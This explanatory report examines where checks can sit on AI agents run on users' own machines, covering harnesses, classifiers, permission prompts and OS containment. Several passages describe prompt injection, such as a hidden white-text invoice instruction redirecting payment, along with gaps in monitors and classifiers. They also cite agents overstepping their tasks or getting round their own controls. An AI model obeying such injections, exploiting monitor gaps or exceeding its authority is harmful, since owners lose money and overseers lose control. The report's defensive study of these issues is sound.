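# Where oversight can sit when capable AI agents run on users' own machines

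## What changes when an agent runs on the user's own machine

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or using websites. Many agents are online services whose provider runs both the model and the program around it on its own servers, so it can record what customers do, block some requests and close accounts. Other agents run on the user's own computer, and many people have installed one since early 2026. Some of these users also run the model on their own machines, in which case the company that made the model can't see how they use it or stop them.

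Anyone who thinks a capable agent needs an outside check therefore has to consider where else to put it. It could go in the agent program or the operating system, or further away, with the sites that distribute models and add-ons, the app stores, the banks and mail providers an agent deals with, or the chip makers. These are all enforcement points, places where someone other than the model can see, limit or stop what an agent does or what its owner installs.

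### One task, from request to payment

Take the owner of a small firm who messages her agent from her phone: tidy my invoices and pay what is due.

Her message goes first to the harness, the program that gives the model context, carries out its actions, and can refuse them or ask for approval. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes this stage in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. The gateway, a module on the owner's computer, connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. When a message comes in, the gateway gathers the chat history, the permitted tools and the available skills (add-on instructions and code that give an agent new abilities) and sends them to a language model. It also handles authentication and access control, so it can block a stranger's message before it reaches the model. The harness's developers can shape this stage through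 the defaults they ship, which the owner can change.

The model only returns text. To see what is in a folder, it must produce a request such as "list the files in Invoices", which the harness carries out or declines. Training makes many models refuse certain tasks. Whoever operates the computer it runs on can also filter the model's input and output.

The harness could ask the owner for permission before acting on the request, but OpenClaw does so only if she turns the prompts on. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that commands on the standard single-owner set-up run without approval, and describes this as a deliberate choice about user experience.

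The command reaches the operating system, which can allow or deny access to a file, a program or the network. A program the owner starts usually has much the same rights as the owner, so the folder opens. Microsoft, Apple or the makers of a Linux distribution set that default, and on a work laptop the employer can make it stricter.

If some of the invoices are scans and the agent has no skill for reading them, the owner, or the agent on her behalf, can download one from a registry, a public service that distributes packages or skills. npm and PyPI are registries for programmers, and ClawHub distributes OpenClaw skills. The registry's operator can refuse a skill or take it down, but taking it down does not by itself remove the copies people already have.

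The harness passes each result back to the model, which returns another request. This loop may repeat dozens of times while the agent renames files and compares due dates with bank statements. Everything the agent reads, including the small print of every invoice, enters the same stream of text as the owner's instruction.

The last step is the payment. The bank can hold the transfer, freeze the account or require her to confirm the payment on her phone. It receives a payment order with valid credentials but doesn't see the conversation that led to it.

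Some chances to intervene came before she sent any message. She bought a computer with a certain chip and installed the harness, perhaps through an app store. If the model runs on her own machine, she downloaded it from a model hub, a site for model files such as Hugging Face or the Ollama library.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) divides the system into seven components, two of which do not appear in the invoice story. The memory system carries information from one session into later ones. Execution nodes are where commands run, and they can include other devices the owner has paired with the gateway, so "the user's own machine" may in practice be a laptop, a phone and a rented server.

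### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published the software in November 2025 under the name Warelay. It went through three more names before becoming OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars on GitHub and 47,700 forks, which are copies that others can develop. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. In March the Chinese government moved to keep it off office computers at state agencies and banks. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August.

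The licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, so no company can recall it. The software is also fairly representative of agents in general. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* notes that proprietary agents often borrow from open projects like it or start as direct copies.

An OpenClaw agent can run any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), read and write files, and use the network. If it has access to a chat channel, it can also send messages to anyone. OpenClaw's maintainers tell users to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model. They say most failures happen because someone messages the agent and it does what that person asks, not because of a clever exploit.

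The same document treats anyone who can edit the configuration files as a trusted operator. On a home computer, that person is the owner. The security model is meant to protect her, her data and her machine from other people, and it includes no role for an outsider who wants to restrict what she does.

### Three set-ups

With a hosted agent, the harness and the model run on a company's servers. TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* gives ChatGPT Work and Microsoft Copilot as examples and points out that the user's files and prompts pass through servers the user does not control. The company can log the invoice job from start to finish, filter the model's output, stop a payment request before it leaves the company's servers, and ban the account. If it finds a fault, it can change the harness or the model for every customer at once.

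An arrangement with a local harness and a remote model splits these powers. This is how most people are meant to run OpenClaw, which works with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and DeepSeek's models among others. The provider's four checks fare differently:

- Account bans still work, but only at that provider. A banned customer can connect the same harness to a competitor's model, or to one at home.
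- Logging becomes partial. The provider receives what the harness sends, which includes the text of any invoice the model has to read and each command the model requests. What the harness and the operating system do afterwards stays on the user's machine, unless the harness reports it back.
- Output filters can still block a reply. Once a reply has left the server, the provider cannot stop the command in it.
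- Remote updates reach the model and may not reach the harness. The provider can replace or withdraw its model on any day. The harness changes only when the owner's copy updates, and an owner with the source code can decline the update or write her own.

A fully local agent runs both the harness and the model on the user's machine, which removes all four checks. The provider has no account to ban and receives no logs, and no filter runs unless the owner installs one. The maker cannot patch or withdraw the model file, so the old version keeps working even if the maker publishes a safer one. Such an agent needs an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The downloaded model keeps its trained tendency to refuse requests, but people can alter the parameters to remove it, and model hubs carry many of these "uncensored" models.

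Even a fully local agent has to go online to pay an invoice. The bank sees the same transfer in all three set-ups.

### What a home computer can run

How much the fully local case matters depends on how capable a model people can run on their own hardware. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single top-end gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The implication for policy, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), is that whatever frontier models can do is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

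The data behind that estimate stop in August 2025. A newer measurement in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (1 June 2026) puts open-weight models four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. Epoch AI compares the difference in capability to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. But this figure covers open models of any size, and the strongest of them do not fit in a home computer. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion. Even after compression to half a byte per parameter, a common way to shrink a model, they need roughly 380 and 850 gigabytes of memory, while a top gaming card has 32.

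By the same arithmetic, a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes, and models of that size have improved fast. In April 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, when the best proprietary models scored 57. By August, its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, had scored 52. Willison (2026) notes in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The flagship of the same family, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 58 and ranked fifth overall, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

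Artificial Analysis now lists the 27B model at 20, apparently because it has rescaled the index, so the old and new scores are not comparable. On the new scale, the model's score halves to 10 with reasoning switched off, so it depends heavily on long reasoning, which the owner of a home machine has to wait for.

Laptops show the same trend. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro and found that the score on the index rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026. The laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes throughout, and the gain came entirely from better models and better compression. The article also converts the rise into a doubling time for intelligence, which an index score can't support. New models are still being released. Hermes (2026), in *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card*, reported that Alibaba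 released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December. Hermes claims to run on an earlier Qwen model, so its praise for the new one is less reliable than the release date.

Benchmarks somewhat overstate how well these models work as agents, because an agent has to keep track of a long history and stay on task for many steps. NVIDIA, which sells the cards, recommends in *Install a local-first AI agent* a 27-billion-parameter model for running OpenClaw on graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory or more, and models as small as 4 billion parameters for cards with 6 to 8. But OpenClaw's own *Local models* recommends about $30,000 of hardware for a comfortable experience and says a single 24-gigabyte card is suitable only for lighter prompts, at slower speed. It also warns that small or heavily compressed models are easier to manipulate into acting against their owner.

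Ellis (2026), who runs a small software business, describes his daily use of local models in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*. He bought a professional graphics card to run them, and it paid for itself in two or three months. He still would not leave the models unsupervised, because they fell into endless loops and made things up, especially when he compressed them to fit a consumer card. He was writing in June, before Qwen 3.8. Small models also recall fewer facts, and according to evidence Artificial Analysis gathered in April, extra reasoning does not make up the difference.

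An agent running on a good gaming PC can probably get through the invoices, but it is more likely than a hosted service to get stuck halfway or be misled by text in one of them.

### Error, attack and misuse

Things can go wrong with the invoices in three quite different ways.

Agent error is harm the owner did not ask for. For example, an agent might mistake a payment reminder for a new bill and pay the supplier twice. In February 2026, a computer science student found that his OpenClaw agent had set up a profile for him on a dating site for AI agents and was screening matches. He had told it to explore platforms for AI agents but had not mentioned dating.

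In an outside attack, a third party deceives the owner or the agent. One of the invoices contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system that reads it to send the money to a different account. This is prompt injection, which hides instructions in content an agent reads to try to turn it against its owner. A malicious skill can also turn an agent against its owner.

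In owner misuse, the owner wants the harmful result. For example, an owner might have the agent write fake invoices and mail them to five hundred companies, hoping that some accounts departments will pay without checking them.

A check that works against errors or attacks can be useless against fraud by the machine's owner, largely because her incentives differ. She wants to prevent errors and attacks, so she will leave a safeguard on if it isn't too annoying, but she has reason to switch it off if she is committing fraud herself.

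A permission prompt before each payment catches the double payment if she reads it, but it catches the altered account number only if she knows the right one or thinks to look it up. A similar prompt before each email would not help against the fake invoices, because the person asked to approve them is the one who ordered them. Screening at the registry could keep out the malicious skill but would not prevent the double payment, which involved no bad add-on. A bank may well query a transfer to an unfamiliar account, but a second payment to a regular supplier looks like ordinary business. A company that hosts the model might notice five hundred fake invoices in its logs, but if the model runs on her own machine, no hosting company has those logs.

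The enforcement points have different operators and come into play at different moments.

| Enforcement point | Who runs it | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Its developers (for OpenClaw, the OpenClaw Foundation) and the owner who configures it | Before each action |
| Operating system | Microsoft, Apple, Google, Linux distributions; the employer on a work machine | When the agent opens a file, a program or a connection |
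| Registry | The operators of npm, PyPI and ClawHub | When someone publishes or installs an add-on |
| Model hub | Hugging Face, Ollama | When someone uploads or downloads a model |
| App store | Apple, Google, Microsoft | Before an app or an update reaches the device |
| Outside services | Banks, mail providers, websites, companies that host models | When the agent connects to them |
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Apple and other makers | At the sale, or in use if the design allows it |

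## The case for checks inside the agent program

Companies that build harnesses argue that the harness is the natural place for a check, because it has both the owner's request and the agent's proposed action before the action runs. The operating system receives only a command and the bank only a payment order, so neither has enough information to tell whether a deletion or payment is part of the job the owner asked for. A company that hosts the model also receives the request and the proposed action, but once the model's reply has left the server, the harness is better placed to stop the command.

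Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a harness for programming work. Claude Code runs on the user's machine and calls a Claude model on remote servers. In its "auto mode", a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the data behind the decision, and an October update announced the same default for most of the company's other apps. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code also use a model to review actions, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes Qwen Code's reviewer as similar to Claude Code's.

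### How a command gets approved

When a model asks the harness to take an action, programmers call the request a tool call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out what happens to it:

1. The harness compares the call with its permission rules. Tools that only read or search pass at once. Users can add rules of their own, for example to let a code formatter run unasked.
2. In manual mode, the harness shows the user a prompt for anything the rules don't cover, including changes to files, and waits for her to allow or refuse it.
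3. In auto mode, edits to files in the project folder also pass at once, because the user can review them through version control. For everything else that the rules don't cover, a classifier takes her place. This is a model that reads part of the session and decides whether the action may go ahead. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Only if that first pass flags the call does the model go over it again, this time reasoning step by step.
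4. If the classifier blocks the call, the harness returns the reason to the agent and tells it to look for a safer route, not a way round the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the harness goes back to asking the user. If the session has no user to ask, because a script started it, the harness shuts the agent down.

The classifier has more than twenty rules about what to block, covering irreversible destruction, sending data outside, weakening security, running code from unknown sources and bypassing the safeguards on shared systems. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

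The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own action, and removes the results of earlier calls so that instructions hidden in a file or web page don't reach the classifier. A separate probe on Anthropic's servers scans those results and adds a warning if it finds what looks like prompt injection. Anthropic acknowledges that removing this material limits the classifier. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a job, the classifier can't tell whether that job belongs to the user.

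A version of auto mode for the invoice job would have the same gap. If the agent mistook a reminder for a new bill, the classifier would receive the owner's instruction to pay what is due and the proposed payment to a regular supplier, but not the bank statement showing that she had already paid, so it would probably let the payment through. It would be much more likely to stop the agent from deleting the accounts folder, because she never asked for that and might not be able to undo it.

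Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has hijacked it through prompt injection, or the model is pursuing a goal of its own. The list doesn't include misuse by the owner. Checking whether the user authorised an action is badly suited to catching such misuse, because the owner ordered the fake invoices herself. Auto mode has some blocks that apply even if she approves the action, mainly on sending secrets or code to outsiders, but she can switch to another mode or run the command herself.

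### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they get, according to Anthropic. Most of these prompts concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to say no when a request seems worth reading. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do over the next hour, while a permission prompt shows a single, often cryptic command and may be the user's fortieth that day.

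Many users skip some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. About 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything, though auto mode suspends the broad ones while it is on.

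In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle agents' permission requests, through 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people. Of the 107 who answered the survey's permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in such surveys, so the real figures are probably worse.

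About three quarters of respondents still look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Whatever the task, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. A harness could enforce limits like these as fixed rules, without asking the user each time.

Refusing one command doesn't show whether the user objects to that command or to the whole approach, and Salerno and colleagues want harnesses to let her say which. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating a long run of approvals as evidence of what a user wants, since she may have approved the requests only because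 she was tired or in a hurry.

### The planted command

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor changed the text of a permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

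Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that humans approved, while humans refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Human approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a harness had required both the classifier and the human to approve each command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Adding human approval would have stopped only six more commands, and the user would have had to answer every prompt. The humans refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where their help was most needed, so the two tend to miss the same commands.

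Tiredness explains part of this, but not most of it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If every tester had been fresh and had caught 17% of the commands the classifier missed, the combined figure would have risen only to about 91%.

A user's click can also do harm if it overrides the classifier. If the classifier only flags commands and the user makes the final decision, a command is stopped only when both object. On these numbers, that would stop 137 commands, or 13%, slightly fewer than the humans stopped without any help. Real users might do better, because the testers saw an ordinary prompt, with no warning that the classifier had objected. Still, a company that adds a human click to a classifier should decide carefully whether the user can override it.

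There are good reasons to discount the headline comparison, but the gap is very large. Anthropic was testing its own product to justify a decision about it. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose, so a developer whose customer database is at stake may well read more closely. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, the easiest kind for a classifier to recognise. Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the classifier did.

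Data from real use support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, drawn from customers who allow the company to use their data. The model looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

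Auto mode was still optional, so those users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. The people who chose it may have been more experienced or used it for different work. The safety systems may also flag sessions in the two modes at different rates, in which case a percentage of flagged sessions would be a poor estimate for sessions in general. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

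### Tests against deliberate attacks

The planted command simulates an agent's own mistake. Outside attacks are a harder test because the attacker can adapt to the check. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

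A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. The same article reports that attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no permission checks, so almost all the resistance came from the models themselves rather than the classifier.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was easier to fool, are more informative about what a reviewer can add. With full access and no review, 19% of the attacks on it succeeded. Codex's automatic review reduced that to 5.8%, stopping roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This matters for people who run small models at home, which OpenClaw's maintainers warn are easier to manipulate. However, Anthropic commissioned the comparison with its competitor, and OpenAI has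 since released a new version of its reviewer.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, and considers auto mode the better solution. He notes that auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands, and wants independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. His main worry is a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary part of running a project's tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against that, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage.

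### Recognising danger and recognising permission

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), an independent test, reported much less favourable results for an earlier version. It used 128 requests for routine system administration, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting a faulty service. The requests varied in how precisely they named their target, how many things they could affect and how much was at stake. A fixed rule determined what the user had authorised in each case. Claude Code, running in isolation, attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them exceeded that authorisation.

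Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions (81%), including some that its design exempts from review. Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% for roughly the same version. The two figures are compatible, as Ji and colleagues stress. Anthropic measured its rate on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped during its own staff's work, so few that the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Ji and colleagues built a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets right next to each other and excluded prompt injection and data theft. Neither figure describes the current version, because Anthropic has since given the classifier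 more context.

The difference between the low and high miss rates makes sense if the classifier is good at recognising danger but much worse at recognising permission. A command to wipe a disk looks dangerous whoever asked for it, but to judge whether the agent may cancel a particular job, the classifier has to work out who owns the job and what the user meant by "my old jobs". In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but mistaken an earlier remark by the user for consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

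A high block rate doesn't show that a reviewer has solved this problem either. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested automated reviewers on pairs of cases that differed only in what the user had permitted. Many of the blocks came from failed reviews rather than correct refusals. Adding a second reviewer removed some errors but also led to the rejection of actions that the user had validly authorised. False blocks matter because they give users a reason to turn the check off. Anthropic's earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees. Most people would tolerate that rate, but they would probably not put up with 31.9% for long.

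### Whether better prompts can bring the human back

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that no classifier can replace the user. The user's instructions are usually too vague to judge actions against, and some of what a reviewer would need, such as how much risk they are willing to take, exists only in the user's head. A better model would still lack that information. The paper adds that an attacker who can fool one language model may be able to fool the model that guards it.

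They also cite industry practice. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined asked for approval while the agent worked, and by their count none relied on a model alone to infer what the user wanted. Anthropic's change of default in August considerably weakens this argument, although auto mode still prompts the user after repeated blocks. Their point about missing information holds up better, and the classifier's trouble with consent supports it. But they concede that current approval prompts work badly, so the question is whether better-designed prompts would help.

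Users could write rules in plain language before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what it had been asked to do. One group was asked to approve each action. Another had a model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

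The people who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, about 40%, compared with 54% for the group with model review and 60% for those who approved everything by hand. (The difference from model review was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.) They blocked so few because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This put off the decision until the agent was at work, and then they usually said yes. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

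Results from the group with model review can be used to check the arithmetic about overrides. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the human, and participants then approved 46% of them. Some of these approvals were probably harmless, since a user may simply like an action they didn't request. Most people in every group were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but far fewer agreed to a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

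Even so, the people who approved every action by hand stopped 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. They had only 18 prompts to review, written in plain language about things anyone understands. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they suggest that human approval catches more when prompts are few and easy to understand.

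*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines what a permission prompt should contain. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report, and the agent later asks permission to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal. The problem is where the file's contents came from, and nothing in the request shows that.

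Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four versions of the approval screen, made 960 decisions, half of them on harmful requests. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. People approved 24.2% with the last version, which organised the same facts as the log by consequence and included a sentence explaining what the file contained and where it was about to go.

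Most of that improvement came from giving people the information at all. The further gain from organising it by consequence is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues put it at about 8 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a range from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8%, and the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. That delay is reasonable for one large payment, but few people would accept it dozens of times a day. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers also had far more reason to stay alert than anyone does in ordinary work.

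A sensible design would therefore ask the human to make only a few decisions, such as whether to approve the initial plan or an email to someone new, and would explain each one properly. The classifier could handle the rest.

### What a fully local agent can use instead

Auto mode's classifier and its probe for prompt injection run on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's machine. When Anthropic described the design, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of its hosted models. The harness on the user's machine enforces the classifier's verdict, but the user's messages and commands go to Anthropic for review. Someone who runs both the harness and the model at home to avoid depending on such a company has to find another reviewer.

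Open-source harnesses offer several partial substitutes. OpenClaw has approval prompts, but they are off by default. Qwen Code can have a model review actions, and because it is open source, a user could in principle make the reviewer a local model. Some open-weight "guard" models, which are trained to judge whether a request or action is safe, are also small enough to run on a home computer.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compared several of these with their own system, Caper, using the same agent model and two sets of tasks. The first set has 682 programming requests that lead to harm if the agent carries them out naively. The second has 102 tasks in which the agent has to run a tool that looks harmless but destroys a file, each paired with a matching task in which the tool is harmless. They also ran Claude Code's auto mode, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the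 classifier, so the auto mode results don't describe Anthropic's actual product.

| Check | Tasks ending in harm, first set | Tasks ending in harm, hidden in a tool | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
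| Auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper with GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The guard models prevented very little harm. On the first set, they prevented between 1 and 4 harmful outcomes per hundred tasks. On the second, Qwen3Guard blocked no commands, so the four-point difference between it and no check must be chance. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, so gaps of that size elsewhere in the table also deserve little weight. The hosted model in the auto mode row did not do much better on the hidden harm, which suggests that the reviewer's size is not the main problem. All these checks judge the text of a command, which doesn't show what the program it starts will do.

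Caper deals with this by running the command first, in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection. It records which files the command read or changed and where the command tried to connect. It then sends a short report to a reviewing model. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. The median approval took about three seconds.

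All of this can run at home, but the reviewer in these tests was a hosted model. When Wu and colleagues substituted a weaker one, the report of effects reduced the share of harmless twins wrongly blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but a third of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, no better than without the report. Home users may soon have a stronger reviewer in Qwen3.8 27B, the home-sized model that matched GPT-5.6 Luna in August, though whether it is equally good at reviewing commands would need a separate test. Caper also can't rehearse anything that takes effect outside the machine, such as the payment at the end of the invoice job.

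The monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' approval screen works without a reviewing model. It records which files the agent built from which sources, compares each proposed action with the limits the user has set, and blocks the action if it would break those limits or if the record is incomplete. Each check took about 24 milliseconds. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on two small open-weight agents, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in 120 runs each with planted malicious content. Without the monitor, harmful actions went through in 52 runs for Llama and 58 for Qwen. With it, they went through in 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

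These are the best figures for a check that a fully local agent could use today, but they come from 24 attack scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves. The monitor also needs the owner to state her limits, such as "summary totals only", and a complete record of the agent's actions. When the researchers withheld part of that record, the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks fell to 76.7%.

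## The case for limits set by the operating system

A check in the harness applies only to what the agent asks the harness to do. If the agent writes a script and asks to run it, the harness receives a single request to run that file, and the script can then empty a folder or upload a document without any further request. But every program has to go through the operating system to open a file or connect to a network, so a limit set there applies no matter which program makes the attempt.

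Microsoft and NVIDIA both argue for limits set by the operating system, and both have products to promote. Microsoft holds that an agent cannot be its own security authority, so something independent has to enforce its limits. NVIDIA points to recent security incidents in which agents got round the controls in their own software to finish a task. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that many tools for governing agents, including Microsoft's own Agent Governance Toolkit, run in the same process as the agent they govern. Such tools can inspect a command's parameters but can't control a second program that the command starts.

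*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. It excludes cases in which the user explicitly asked for the destruction. Failures in the harness contributed to 218 of the reports. In 77, a rule covered the harness's built-in tools but not shell commands, so an agent that couldn't read a file with the built-in tool could print the same file from the command line. In 52, a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect. For example, blocking "rm", the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop a line of Python from deleting them.

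These counts show that filtering commands by their wording is a poor way to protect files. They don't measure how often agents go wrong, because people post their worst experiences and 83 of the reports describe a weakness without any demonstrated harm.

### Why an agent can open everything its owner can

Every program on a desktop computer runs under a user account. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks the file's permissions to decide whether that account may open it. If one program starts another, the second normally runs under the same account. So when the owner of the small firm starts her harness, it can open any file she can, and so can the scripts the agent writes and any packages those scripts install. That includes her invoices, but also her family photos, her browser's saved logins and the keys she uses to connect to other computers.

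This design dates from when several people shared one computer. It still protects people from each other quite well, but it gives the owner very little protection from her own programs. That was tolerable while programs mostly did what their makers designed them to do, but an agent works out what to do as it goes along, partly from text that strangers wrote.

Phone operating systems are stricter. Android gives each app its own account, so one app can't open another's private files, and the user has to agree before an app can use the camera or read the contacts. Apple confines iPhone apps in much the same way. The rules are looser on a Mac, where apps from Apple's store run in a sandbox, a restricted environment, while other apps must ask before they open folders such as Documents. However, macOS generally treats a command-line program as part of the terminal app that started it. If the owner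 has given her terminal access to her documents, an agent she runs there gets the same access without macOS asking her again.

Desktop systems can't simply copy the way phones isolate apps, because much of the point of an agent is that it works across apps. An agent that could open only its own files would be no use for the invoices. It needs access to only some of the owner's things, and someone has to specify which.

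### Microsoft's containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is the most ambitious attempt to build this kind of containment into a desktop system. Microsoft released an early preview shortly after its June 2026 developer conference and the general version in October. A developer or an administrator lists the files and network destinations an agent needs, and Windows blocks access to everything else. The list is stored outside the container, so neither the agent nor any code it writes can add to it.

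Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes containers of several strengths, the lightest of which is process isolation. The program still runs within the owner's session, but Windows blocks access to files and network domains that the policy doesn't list. Process isolation adds little delay, which matters for a coding agent that runs hundreds of short commands. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot uses it for code that the model generates.

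Session isolation gives the agent its own account and session, separate from the owner's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. The agent can't read a password the owner has just copied or fake a click in the owner's banking window. Because the agent has a separate account, ordinary file permissions can limit it to what someone has shared with it. If a folder disappears, the owner can tell from the logs whether they or the agent deleted it. The first release supported only sessions without a visible desktop, so it couldn't run agents that work by clicking through apps.

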